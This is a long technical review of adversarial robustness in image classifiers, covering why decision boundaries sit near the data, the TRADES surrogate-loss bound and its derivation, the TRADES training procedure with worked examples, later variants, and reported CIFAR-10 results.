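Fragile features explain why the boundary is near. If a small change to a feature flips the label, the boundary must lie within that change. Ilyas and colleagues make this connection explicit for two Gaussian classes. They prove that, for a given total variance, the extra loss under attack is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions and larger when they vary much less in some directions than in others.

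Whether moving the boundary away from the data reduces accuracy depends on why the boundary is close. If it leans along an uninformative direction, straightening it does not reduce accuracy. In the Gaussian example, however, ignoring the fragile feature reduces accuracy from 98.7% to 84%.

### Excess dimension

Salvatore and colleagues instead attribute the boundary's nearness to the high dimension of the regions that a network confidently assigns to each class. This dimension is about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real images. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring images, gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images.

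The gap also appears with larger images. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it was over 130,000 dimensions against about 20. In CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the regions for a string of gibberish had about the same dimension as those for meaningful descriptions.

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 71%. The dimension of their regions fell to about 250 for the most robust. The average squared distance from random noise to a region rose from near 0 for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest. The researchers plotted these relationships but gave no correlation coefficients.

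None of the networks was trained explicitly to reduce this dimension, so the comparison cannot show that reducing it would improve robustness. Adversarial training might move the boundary and shrink the dimension independently. Low dimension also does not seem necessary for moderate robustness, since one network had a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though its class regions had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions.

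The 90% probability threshold that defines a region creates another problem. On test images they classify correctly, ordinary networks often give the predicted class a probability of at least 95%, while robust networks typically give it 60–70%. Noise may therefore have to move farther to reach a robust network's region simply because that network is less confident. Dividing all logits by a constant greater than 1 would shrink the regions without moving the decision boundary.

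Most of the distances are also from random noise, whereas robustness depends on distances from real images. Salvatore and colleagues compared the two kinds of distance for the "truck" class and found them strongly correlated, with real images slightly closer to the region.

Their ellipsoid model offers a reason why dimension should matter. Let a class region be a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point in a cube with D dimensions and sides of length 1. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

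(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the difference has a length of about √(d/6), and the ellipsoid covers R of it.

For a wide ellipsoid, raising d removes most of the distance. But if R is close to 0, the two terms add up to D/6 for any d. High dimension therefore brings a region close only if the region is also wide. Salvatore and colleagues chose radii between 6 and 30 to match an estimate of a real region's volume, but the dimension they measured across the 18 networks does not depend on width, since doubling all the variances would leave it unchanged.

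### How gradient descent can choose a fragile network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that training can pick a fragile network even when an equally accurate robust one exists. In such cases, the data cannot be the whole explanation. (The Shamir here is Ohad Shamir, not the Adi Shamir of the dimpled manifold.)

They illustrate the idea with d training examples in d dimensions, half positive and half negative. Each example has the value √d in its own position and 0 everywhere else. The table compares two networks that have one hidden unit per position. Both add up the units for the positions of the positive examples and subtract those for the negative ones. The distances are from each example to each network's boundary when d = 3,072.

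| Output of unit i | Network's output on each example | ℓ2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, 2xᵢ/√d − 1) | ±1, all correct | 27.7 |
| max(0, xᵢ/√d) | ±1, all correct | about 1.4 |

In the robust network, the −1 keeps a unit off until its input value exceeds half of √d, so small changes to the other values have no effect. In the fragile network, every unit for the opposite class is at the point of switching on. Small effects add up, so an attacker can reverse the output from +1 to −1 by adding 0.072 to each of those 1,536 values, a change with a total length of only 2.8.

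The fragile network has smaller weights, and training tends to favour small weights. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe what happens when gradient descent takes extremely small steps on the logistic loss. Once the network fits all the training examples well enough, the direction of its weights θ approaches one that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for this problem:

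minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

where N(xᵢ) is the network's output. This rewards a large output for the size of the weights, which does not guarantee a large distance to the boundary in input space.

Vardi and colleagues prove that every two-layer network that satisfies these conditions is fragile, however many hidden units it has, if the training examples are nearly perpendicular and both classes are well represented. With m examples, an attacker can fool the network with a change of order √(d/m), whereas a robust network would require one of order √d. The attacker multiplies each example by the sign of its label and adds the results. The effect of this change on the output grows in proportion to m, but its length grows only as √m. The same change works on every training example, with its sign reversed for one of the two classes.

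The theorem covers only training points, and only training sets that are small relative to the dimension. In experiments with larger sets, a single small change still reversed the labels of at least 92% of the training examples. Varying the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the result to new inputs. Their data form k well-separated clusters, each with one of two labels. They prove that gradient descent reaches a network that classifies new inputs accurately, but that changing those inputs by an amount of order √(d/k) reverses nearly all of its answers. They also prove that there is an accurate two-layer network that withstands changes of up to √d/8. If the clusters are tight, even the nearest-neighbour rule is accurate and much more robust than the trained network. The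 gap between the trained and robust networks grows with the number of clusters, so the theorem does not predict much fragility when there are only a few.

Images are not known to form nearly perpendicular clusters, and modern networks have many more than two layers. The proofs therefore show that training can cause fragility, but not that it does so in image networks.

Gradient descent does not always favour fragile solutions either. *Feature Averaging* (2024) attributes this fragility to networks averaging the features of clusters that share a label. When each cluster has its own label, gradient descent can learn the features separately and reach a more robust network, even though some fragile networks fit those labels equally well. The paper reports a similar contrast between the features learned by CIFAR-10 networks trained with two labels and with ten. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks train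 with ten labels and are still easy to fool, so if averaging is the cause, ten labels are not enough to prevent it.

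## The bound that turns boundary error into a trainable loss

If ordinary training leaves the boundary close to the data, an obvious remedy is to train the network to reduce boundary error as well as natural error. Gradient descent cannot do this directly because both errors are counts, to which each example adds either 0 or 1. A small change to the network's parameters usually leaves the counts unchanged, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists, as Frank (2025) explains for natural error in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. Zhang and colleagues replace both counts with surrogate losses that have useful gradients, and prove that the result is an upper bound on robust error.

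### Calibrated losses and the ψ-transform

Let α = f(x)y, which is positive when a two-class classifier f labels x correctly. A surrogate loss φ(α) is large when α is negative and small when α is well above zero. Two examples are the hinge loss, max(1 − α, 0), and the logistic loss, log₂(1 + exp(−α)).

Minimising a surrogate loss helps only if it leads to the right labels. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) give the weakest condition that ensures this. Suppose the label at some input is positive with probability η. A classifier that gives this input a score of α has an expected loss of

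ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α)

Let H(η) be the lowest expected loss any score can achieve, and H⁻(η) the lowest expected loss among scores that are 0 or have the wrong sign. The loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) whenever η ≠ 1/2, so that failing to pick the more likely label always raises the expected loss.

A convex loss meets this condition exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and has a negative slope there. Bartlett and colleagues give an example that fails because it has a kink at 0, with φ(α) = exp(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and φ(α) = exp(−α) for α > 0. When the positive label has a probability of 40%, the score that minimises the expected loss is 0, which favours neither label.

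The ψ-transform measures how much the wrong label raises the loss. If η = 0.8, answering "negative" is wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%, an excess error of θ = 0.6. For a score α between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is 1 − 0.6α. The lowest loss is 0.4, at α = 1, and the lowest loss without a positive score is 1, at α = 0. The difference is again 0.6, whereas for the logistic loss it is 0.278. ψ(θ) is this difference as a function of θ or, if that function is not convex, the largest convex function below it.

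| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | Excess error possible when the excess loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − α, 0) | θ | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(α) | θ | 0.01 |
| Exponential | exp(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.14 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + exp(−α)) | ½(1 − θ)log₂(1 − θ) + ½(1 + θ)log₂(1 + θ) | 0.12 |

The last column comes from a theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which holds for every classifier and every distribution:

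ψ(R_nat(f) − R*_nat) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ

Here R_φ(f) is the average surrogate loss, and a star marks the lowest value that any classifier can achieve. The proof starts by writing the excess natural error as an average over all inputs, counting θ where the classifier picks the less likely label and 0 elsewhere. Since ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, ψ of this average is at most the same average with ψ(θ) in place of θ. Wherever the classifier picks the less likely label, ψ(θ) is at most H⁻ − H, which is at most the extra surrogate loss at that input.

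### The upper bound

Robust error is natural error plus boundary error, so

R_rob(f) − R*_nat = [R_nat(f) − R*_nat] + R_bdy(f)

Calibration makes ψ invertible, so the part in brackets is at most ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ). Three steps then bound the boundary error.

1. Boundary error counts the correctly classified inputs within ε of the boundary. Count the misclassified ones as well. The total cannot fall, and the label y no longer matters.
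2. An input x is in this count if f(x′)f(x) ≤ 0 for some x′ within ε. Dividing the product by a positive number λ does not change its sign. The count is therefore the average, over inputs, of the maximum over x′ of an indicator that equals 1 when f(x′)f(x)/λ ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise.
3. Replace the indicator with φ, which is at least as large.

The result is Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues:

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + average of [ maximum over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(x′)f(x)/λ) ]

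The last term is the robustness penalty. Step 3 requires φ to be at least 1 at 0 and at all negative values, because the indicator is 1 whenever the product is 0 or negative. With natural logarithms, the logistic loss at 0 is only 0.69. A classifier that matched the labels in the alternating-strip example, but with tiny scores, would then have a penalty of about 0.69 and a boundary error of 1. Using base 2 raises the loss at 0 to 1, and Bartlett and colleagues prove that, for any calibrated loss, some constant multiple lies above the indicator. The theorem omits the condition on negative values, but all four losses in the table meet it.

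### Three points on a line

Consider three equally likely inputs, −2, 0.3 and 2, with the first labeled negative and the others positive. Let ε = 0.5, λ = 1 and f(x) = x + b, and use the hinge loss. Each input has only one possible label, so both starred quantities are 0. With b = 0, the classifier gets every input right, but it misclassifies 0.3 if an attacker moves it to −0.2.

The hinge loss at 0.3 is 0.7, and the worst product there is 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06, which gives a penalty of 1.06. The other two inputs add nothing, so the bound is (0.7 + 1.06)/3 ≈ 0.587, while the robust error is 1/3. The table shows the effect of raising b. Its last column gives the average worst hinge loss, φ(f(x′)y). Standard adversarial training minimises this average, which is also an upper bound on robust error.

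| b | Robust error | Bound from Theorem 3.1 | Worst-case hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.587 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.547 | 0.367 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0.300 |

Raising b from 0 to 0.1 does not change the robust error, but it lowers the bound, so gradient descent has a direction to follow. The bound can reach 0 here, for example with f(x) = 1.2(x + 0.85), which puts the boundary midway between −2 and 0.3.

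Zhang and colleagues criticise the worst-case loss because it might not be a tight bound on robust error. In this example it is tighter than their own bound. With b = 0, no choice of λ would reverse that, because the penalty is always at least 1/3 and the total at least 0.567. The clearer advantage of their bound is its separate terms for accuracy and robustness, which a designer can weight differently.

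### What "tight" means

Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as the tightest possible bound "uniform over all probability distributions and measurable predictors". For losses that approach 0 as α grows, Theorem 3.2 shows that for any excess robust error θ between 0 and 1, some distribution, classifier and λ bring the two sides of the bound as close together as desired. The theorem does not imply that the two sides are close for a trained network on real images.

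The proof adapts a two-point construction by Bartlett and colleagues. Both points are more often positive than negative, but the classifier labels everything negative. Suppose each point is positive with probability 0.8 and the classifier's score is always −0.01. The robust error is 0.8 and the lowest possible natural error is 0.2, so the left side of the bound is 0.6. The excess hinge loss is 0.606. With λ = 0.0001, the penalty is 0, so the right side is also 0.606, which is 0.006 more than the left.

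This classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is 0 and all of its excess error is natural error. The construction therefore shows that the ψ⁻¹ term cannot be smaller in general, but it does not test how closely the penalty follows the boundary error when that error is above zero.

### The check on handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two sides of the bound on the MNIST digits 1 and 3. They trained a small convolutional network with the hinge loss and ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, and used a 20-step PGD attack to approximate the maximum. An ordinary network made no errors, so they set both starred quantities to 0. They report robust accuracy and the difference between the two sides, and the other values can be calculated from these.

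| λ | Excess robust error | Bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0057 | 0.0124 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0059 | 0.0118 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.0131 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0125 | 0.0059 |

The bound is about twice the error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is tight because the differences between the two are very small, but the error itself is equally small. Almost all of the bound is the penalty, since the average hinge loss is below 0.0007. On CIFAR-10, a bound of twice the error would be useless for a network like the one that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained, because its robust error is at least 54.2% and the bound would exceed 100%.

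### From the theorem to the algorithm

TRADES minimises a loss that differs from the bound in several ways.

- **The ψ inverse disappears.** Zhang and colleagues leave it out for simplicity and rely on λ to reflect its effect roughly. This changes nothing for the hinge loss, where ψ(θ) = θ. For the logistic loss, ψ⁻¹ has a slope of about 5.9 when the excess loss is 0.01 and 1.1 when it is 0.25, so a constant weight can match it at only one level. The simplified sum is still an upper bound on robust error itself, because φ lies above the count of mistakes.
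- **λ moves outside the loss.** In the theorem, the hinge penalty vanishes once the product of scores reaches λ. If 1/λ multiplies the penalty instead, the product must reach 1 whatever λ is. An input exactly on the boundary then adds 1/λ rather than 1, so the sum may fall below the robust error when 1/λ is less than 1.
- **Two classes become many.** The product f(x′)f(x) has no direct equivalent for ten scores. Zhang and colleagues substitute a multi-class loss between the two outputs but do not extend the theorem to it.
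- **The exact maximum becomes a search.** PGD may miss the worst x′, and the measured penalty can then be smaller than the boundary error.
- **The distribution becomes a sample.** The theorem concerns averages over all possible inputs, and Zhang and colleagues leave its extension to finite training sets for future work.

The guarantee depends on the choice of multi-class loss. According to *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021), the released code searches for the perturbation with the largest KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a perturbation changes two class probabilities from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the label changes, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001 bits. The cross-entropy between the same outputs is just over 1 bit. With KL divergence as the penalty, the equivalent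 of φ(0) ≥ 1 fails, so a small penalty no longer guarantees a small boundary error.

### Later repairs and objections

*Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) proves a bound of the same form in which the maximum covers only perturbed inputs whose true label is unchanged. Computing this maximum exactly requires an oracle that gives the true label of every perturbed input.

Minimising a surrogate loss may not lead to the lowest robust error, since calibration in Bartlett and colleagues' sense concerns only natural error. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama prove in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) that no convex loss is calibrated for robust error among linear classifiers. When the two labels are almost equally likely, a convex loss favours scores near 0, which are the easiest to attack. Convex losses can be calibrated if the labels are predictable enough at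 every input.

Frank gives a simple example, with classifiers of any kind allowed, in which the worst-case convex loss can approach its lowest possible value while the robust error stays at 1. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. A classifier gives the centre a tiny negative score and every other point a tiny positive one. An attacker can move every input from the positive class to the centre, and inputs from the negative class are already misclassified, so the robust error is 1. A constant classifier would have a robust error of only 1/2. As the tiny scores shrink towards 0, the worst-case convex loss approaches its lowest possible value.

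These negative results concern the worst-case loss φ(f(x′)y), whereas the TRADES penalty uses a product of two scores. With this penalty, the two classifiers in Frank's example have different total losses. Under the hinge loss with λ = 1, the total is about 2 for the classifier with tiny scores and 1 for the classifier with a constant score of 1. This one example does not show that TRADES finds the most robust classifier in general.

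The failure also cannot occur when the classes are at least 2ε apart. Frank proves that excess robust error is then at most the worst-case surrogate loss divided by φ(0), even for convex losses. The CIFAR-10 images that Yang and colleagues measured meet this condition at the usual ε. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) similarly finds that many losses used in practice have no guarantee, and obtains positive results by assuming that the problem is realizable, meaning roughly that some available classifier makes no errors.

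Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) offer a fix for classification with many classes in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*. They add a term to the ordinary loss. This term is a weight ν times the largest change that a perturbation within the budget can cause in the gaps between the correct class's score and the others. They prove that excess robust error is at most a constant times the difference between this loss and the lowest achievable value of another, smaller loss, plus a correction that is often zero. Because the two losses differ, the bound may stay above zero even for the best network.

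On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues' method beat TRADES with all three networks they tried, by at least 0.6 percentage points under AutoAttack, and also had higher natural accuracy. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) presents the same family of losses and also reports better results than TRADES. But the derivation requires the weight ν to be at least √(n − 1)/ρ for n classes, where ρ is a scale for the scores. With ten classes and ρ = 1, ν must be at least 3, but Mao and colleagues used 1 in their experiments, so their proof does not cover the loss that beat TRADES.

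## The TRADES training procedure, step by step

For classifiers with any number of classes, TRADES training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise the average over the training images of

cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β · [ maximum over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) ]

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for the image x, y is the correct label, and β is 1/λ from the bound. For two lists of probabilities p and q, the KL divergence is

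KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + p₁₀ log(p₁₀/q₁₀)

It is 0 when the two lists are the same and positive otherwise. The first term of the loss is small when the network confidently gives the unmodified image its correct label. The second term is small when the output stays nearly the same for every allowed change to the image.

Zhang and colleagues write the penalty as a cross-entropy between the two outputs, but their released code and later descriptions, such as *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), use the KL divergence. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of p(x), which measures how uncertain the clean output is. The entropy doesn't depend on x′, so both versions have the same worst perturbation. The weight updates differ, because the cross-entropy version also rewards confident outputs on clean images.

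### One training step

For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. Copy each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every colour value.
2. Run PGD from each noisy copy to raise the KL divergence between the outputs for the image and its copy. As usual, each update moves every colour value by a fixed step and keeps it within ε of the original.
3. Compute the full loss with the final copies, average its gradient with respect to θ over the batch, and take one gradient descent step.

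Without the noise, the copy would be identical to the image, so the divergence would be at its minimum of 0, its gradient would be zero, and the search would never start. A standard deviation of 0.001 is only about a quarter of a pixel level on the 0–255 scale, but it is enough because PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so even a tiny gradient produces a full step. The attack in standard adversarial training can start at the image itself because the cross-entropy with the correct label usually has a nonzero gradient there.

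For their main CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues used ε = 0.031 in ℓ∞, ten steps of 0.007, and β = 6. They trained for 100 passes through the data in batches of 128. Ten steps could move a colour value by 0.07, more than twice ε, so the search can reach the limit and still have steps left to reverse direction. Researchers still use almost the same settings. *TASER* (2026), for example, trains TRADES networks with β = 6, ε = 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255.

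The search slows training because each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training. A single large step would be faster but can fail badly. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies networks trained against a one-step attack whose accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses to nearly 0%. One such network was still accurate after a one-step change of 6/255 but not after one of 2/255. Training had removed the errors at the points the attack reached but left others closer to the original image.

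### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. The network gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the clean image, and 0.45 and 0.55 for the perturbed copy, so the perturbation changes the predicted label.

- The cross-entropy on the clean image is −log 0.7 ≈ 0.357.
- The KL divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.45) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.55) ≈ 0.127.
- With β = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.357 + 6 × 0.127 ≈ 1.12.

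For the same perturbed output, the loss in standard adversarial training is −log 0.45 ≈ 0.80. How the two losses change with the network's outputs matters more than their size, so the table gives the gradient of each loss with respect to the correct class's logit. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a negative number means that training pushes the logit up.

| Loss | Logit for the clean image | Logit for the perturbed image |
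|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0 | −0.55 |
| TRADES, cross-entropy term | −0.30 | 0 |
| TRADES, penalty with β = 6 | +1.32 | −1.50 |
| TRADES, total | +1.02 | −1.50 |

Both methods raise the correct class's logit on the perturbed image. TRADES also lowers it on the clean image, which also brings the two outputs closer together. In this example, the penalty outweighs the cross-entropy term, so training makes the network less confident in a correct answer. These changes would reduce the loss if the two outputs could move independently, but in an actual training step they cannot, because the same weights produce both.

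### How the penalty moves the boundary, and when it need not

In the example, the decision boundary passes between the image and its perturbed copy. If training raises the correct class's logit on the copy until it is the largest, the boundary moves beyond the copy.

Only the cross-entropy term keeps training from settling on a constant classifier, which would reduce the penalty to 0. Zhang and colleagues note that in their alternating-strip problem, the best solution approaches the classifier that matches the labels as β approaches 0, and the one that always predicts "positive" as β grows.

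The penalty can also fall without the boundary moving. If the network in the worked example halves all its logits, the probability of the correct class becomes 0.60 on the clean image and 0.47 on the copy, and the label still changes at the same place. But the KL divergence falls from 0.127 to 0.034, and the total loss falls from 1.12 to 0.71. Halving the logits lowers the total loss here only if β is large, since with β = 1 the total would rise from 0.48 to 0.54. The cross-entropy version of the penalty would also reduce the benefit, and the total would fall by only about 1%.

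The penalty does not depend on whether the clean answer is right. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 on the clean image and 0.55 on the copy. The perturbation has corrected a mistake, but the KL divergence is again 0.127, and the penalty pulls the copy's output back towards the wrong answer. This happens because the proof of the bound drops the label.

For the same reason, the search looks for the largest change in output, which may not be the most harmful one. With the original clean output of 0.7 and 0.3, another perturbation might produce 0.9 and 0.1. This perturbation makes the network more confident in the correct answer, but the search would choose it over the one that changes the label because its KL divergence is larger, at 0.154. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes adding the cross-entropy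 with the correct label to what the attack maximises. The harmful perturbation would then score 0.93 and the harmless one 0.26.

### Comparison with adversarial training and logit pairing

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) writes several training methods as the loss on the clean image plus β times a penalty R. If R is the loss on the perturbed image minus the loss on the clean one, β = 1 gives standard adversarial training and β = 1/2 gives an equal mix of the two losses. Replacing R with the KL divergence gives TRADES. In the worked example, R is 0.44 for adversarial training. This difference would be negative if the perturbation made the correct class more likely, whereas the KL divergence is never negative.

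The two objectives would be closely related if the KL divergence were a true distance, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Pang and colleagues prove that, with any such distance in place of the KL divergence and β ≥ 1,

adversarial training loss ≤ TRADES loss ≤ (1 + 2β) · adversarial training loss

The proof applies the triangle inequality to the true probabilities, the clean output and the perturbed output. If either loss reaches 0, so does the other. But for β = 6, the upper limit is 13 times the lower one, which is loose enough that different networks can minimize the two losses when neither can reach 0. The theorem also doesn't cover the usual version of TRADES, because the KL divergence is not a true distance.

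*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) describes an earlier method that looks more like TRADES. The method trains on both clean and perturbed images and adds a penalty on the difference between their logits.

| Method | What the attack maximises | Where training uses the correct label | Penalty on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Cross-entropy with the label | Perturbed image | None |
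| Adversarial logit pairing | Cross-entropy with the label | Both images | ℓ2 difference between logits |
| TRADES | KL divergence between outputs | Clean image | KL divergence between outputs |

Adding 5 to every logit of the perturbed image changes the ℓ2 logit-pairing penalty but not the KL divergence, because the probabilities stay the same. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their penalty comes from a theorem about calibrated losses, while the logit-pairing penalty has no such guarantee. This advantage is limited in practice because the theorem covers only two classes and the KL divergence doesn't meet its conditions.

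Kannan and colleagues also tried logit pairing on random pairs of clean images, penalising the difference between their logits. To their surprise, this gave high accuracy under PGD on MNIST and SVHN without adversarial examples in training. The paired images usually came from different classes, so making their logits similar is unlikely to have helped in itself. The researchers suspected that the penalty worked by shrinking the logits, which discourages overconfidence. On MNIST, penalising the size of the logits directly worked even better.

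*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that the main effect of adversarial logit pairing is similar, because it lowers the correct class's logit on the clean image and raises the others. The TRADES penalty does the same in the worked example, so some of its benefit may come from lower confidence. We can't tell how much from higher accuracy under PGD, because lower confidence might weaken the attack without moving the boundary.

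### Training on images without labels

The TRADES penalty compares two outputs of the same network, so it does not need correct labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that unlabelled images can therefore improve the estimate of this penalty. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that several groups had this idea at about the same time.

In practice, researchers often give the unlabelled images labels anyway. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes the procedure, called robust self-training:

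1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use its predictions as labels for the unlabelled data.
3. Train a robust model on both sets together.

Because the new images have predicted labels, they also contribute to the accuracy term. If they contributed only to the penalty, adding more of them would push the model more strongly towards outputs that barely change, including constant ones, unless the designer reduced β.

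*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applied robust self-training to CIFAR-10 with 50,000 labelled and 500,000 unlabelled images. The resulting network was more robust than the original TRADES network at every value of ε tested. With ordinary training, the same extra images raised natural accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, to 96.4%.

Label quality still matters. In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019), the first model labelled about 73% of the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images correctly. A method that labelled 80–90% correctly improved both the natural and the robust accuracy of networks trained with TRADES.

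Generated images can serve the same purpose. Pang and colleagues used a million images generated by a diffusion model that was trained only on the original training set. With this much data and a large network, reducing β from 6 to 3 raised natural accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 61%. They used a squared-error version of the loss, so the result may not hold exactly for the KL version.

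### Changes to the penalty

Pang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in TRADES with the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of probabilities. In the worked example the two measures are nearly equal, with a squared error of 0.125 and a KL divergence of 0.127. But if the output changes from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.01 and 0.99, the KL divergence is 4.5, while the squared error is only 1.9 and can never exceed 2. Very large changes in output therefore dominate training less when the squared error is used.

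With a small network on CIFAR-10, the squared error raised natural accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5%. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 0.3 percentage points, about as much as it varied between runs. In a separate test with adversarial training, plain distances did worse than squared distances, even though the theory applies most directly to plain distances.

Another line of work takes the KL divergence apart. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, prove that it has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses:

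¼ Σⱼₖ pⱼpₖ (Δⱼₖ − Δ′ⱼₖ)² − Σⱼ pⱼ log p′ⱼ

Here p and p′ are the clean and perturbed probabilities, and Δⱼₖ and Δ′ⱼₖ are the differences between the logits of classes j and k on the two images. The first part is a weighted squared error that moves only the clean logits, because the gradient calculation treats its weights and the perturbed logits as constants. The second part is a cross-entropy with the clean probabilities as its target, and it moves only the perturbed logits. In the worked example, the first part pulls down the network's confidence on the clean image.

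The weights pⱼpₖ shrink as the network becomes confident. With two classes, the weight is 0.21 for a clean output of 0.7 and 0.3, but about 0.01 for 0.99 and 0.01. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, raise the weights to the power 0.4, which reduces the ratio between these two weights from 21 to about 3.4. They also let the squared error move both sets of logits, and they calculate the weights from the average output for each class, because the output for a single difficult image may be wrong. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time to an improved version of TRADES on CIFAR-100.

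| Penalty | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Sum of the two losses | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared error moves both sets of logits | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| More even weights | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| Weights from class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The first two rows are nearly equal, as the proof implies. Most of the improvement comes from the weights, and passing the squared error's gradient to both sets of logits adds little. The gain in robustness is smaller when training data is plentiful. With 20 million generated images on CIFAR-10, replacing the KL divergence with the new loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 67.31% to 67.75% and slightly lowered natural accuracy.

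Other recent versions mix the same components. *D2R* (2025) combines the KL divergence with the squared error. *RegMix* (2025) uses two KL terms with unequal weights. The terms differ because the KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. In the worked example, it is 0.127 in one direction and 0.135 in the other. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve machine-learning methods, the model Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote a variant that adds a cross-entropy loss on the perturbed image and gives more weight to images on which the attack currently fools the classifier.

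TRADES also has uses besides defending standard image classifiers. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* uses it as a measuring tool, with β = 5 and ε = 4/255. The penalty discourages a network from using fragile features, so the network's accuracy indicates how well the remaining features work alone.

*DAC-LoRA* (2025) adapts the idea to few-shot learning, in which a pre-trained model learns a new task from a handful of examples. Its penalty measures the angle between the model's internal representations of the clean and perturbed images, instead of the KL divergence between class probabilities. The penalty therefore needs neither labels nor a fixed list of classes. But it is less closely tied to the original bound, because two representations can point in nearly the same direction and still lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

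## TRADES under attack: reported accuracy, stronger tests and current standing

When TRADES appeared in 2019, the best CIFAR-10 defences in a recent review by Athalye and co-authors had a robust accuracy of about 47%. Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% for TRADES in the same setting. Later tests lowered that figure, and a simple change to ordinary adversarial training matched TRADES. Still, several of the most robust networks in 2026, with scores above 70%, were trained with the TRADES loss.

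### The 2019 results

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a 34-layer wide residual network and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The last column below gives the difference between the two accuracies, which is a lower bound on the boundary error.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | 40.26% |
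| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 39.50% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 28.31% |

With β = 1, TRADES had slightly higher natural and robust accuracy than adversarial training. With β = 6, its natural accuracy was 2.4 points lower than that of adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher.

Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy at β = 6 only to 56.43%. Other attacks were weaker than PGD. The network kept 61.38% accuracy under DeepFool and 81.24% under an attack by Carlini and Wagner.

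Zhang and colleagues also varied β on a smaller network, ResNet-18. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results.

| β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
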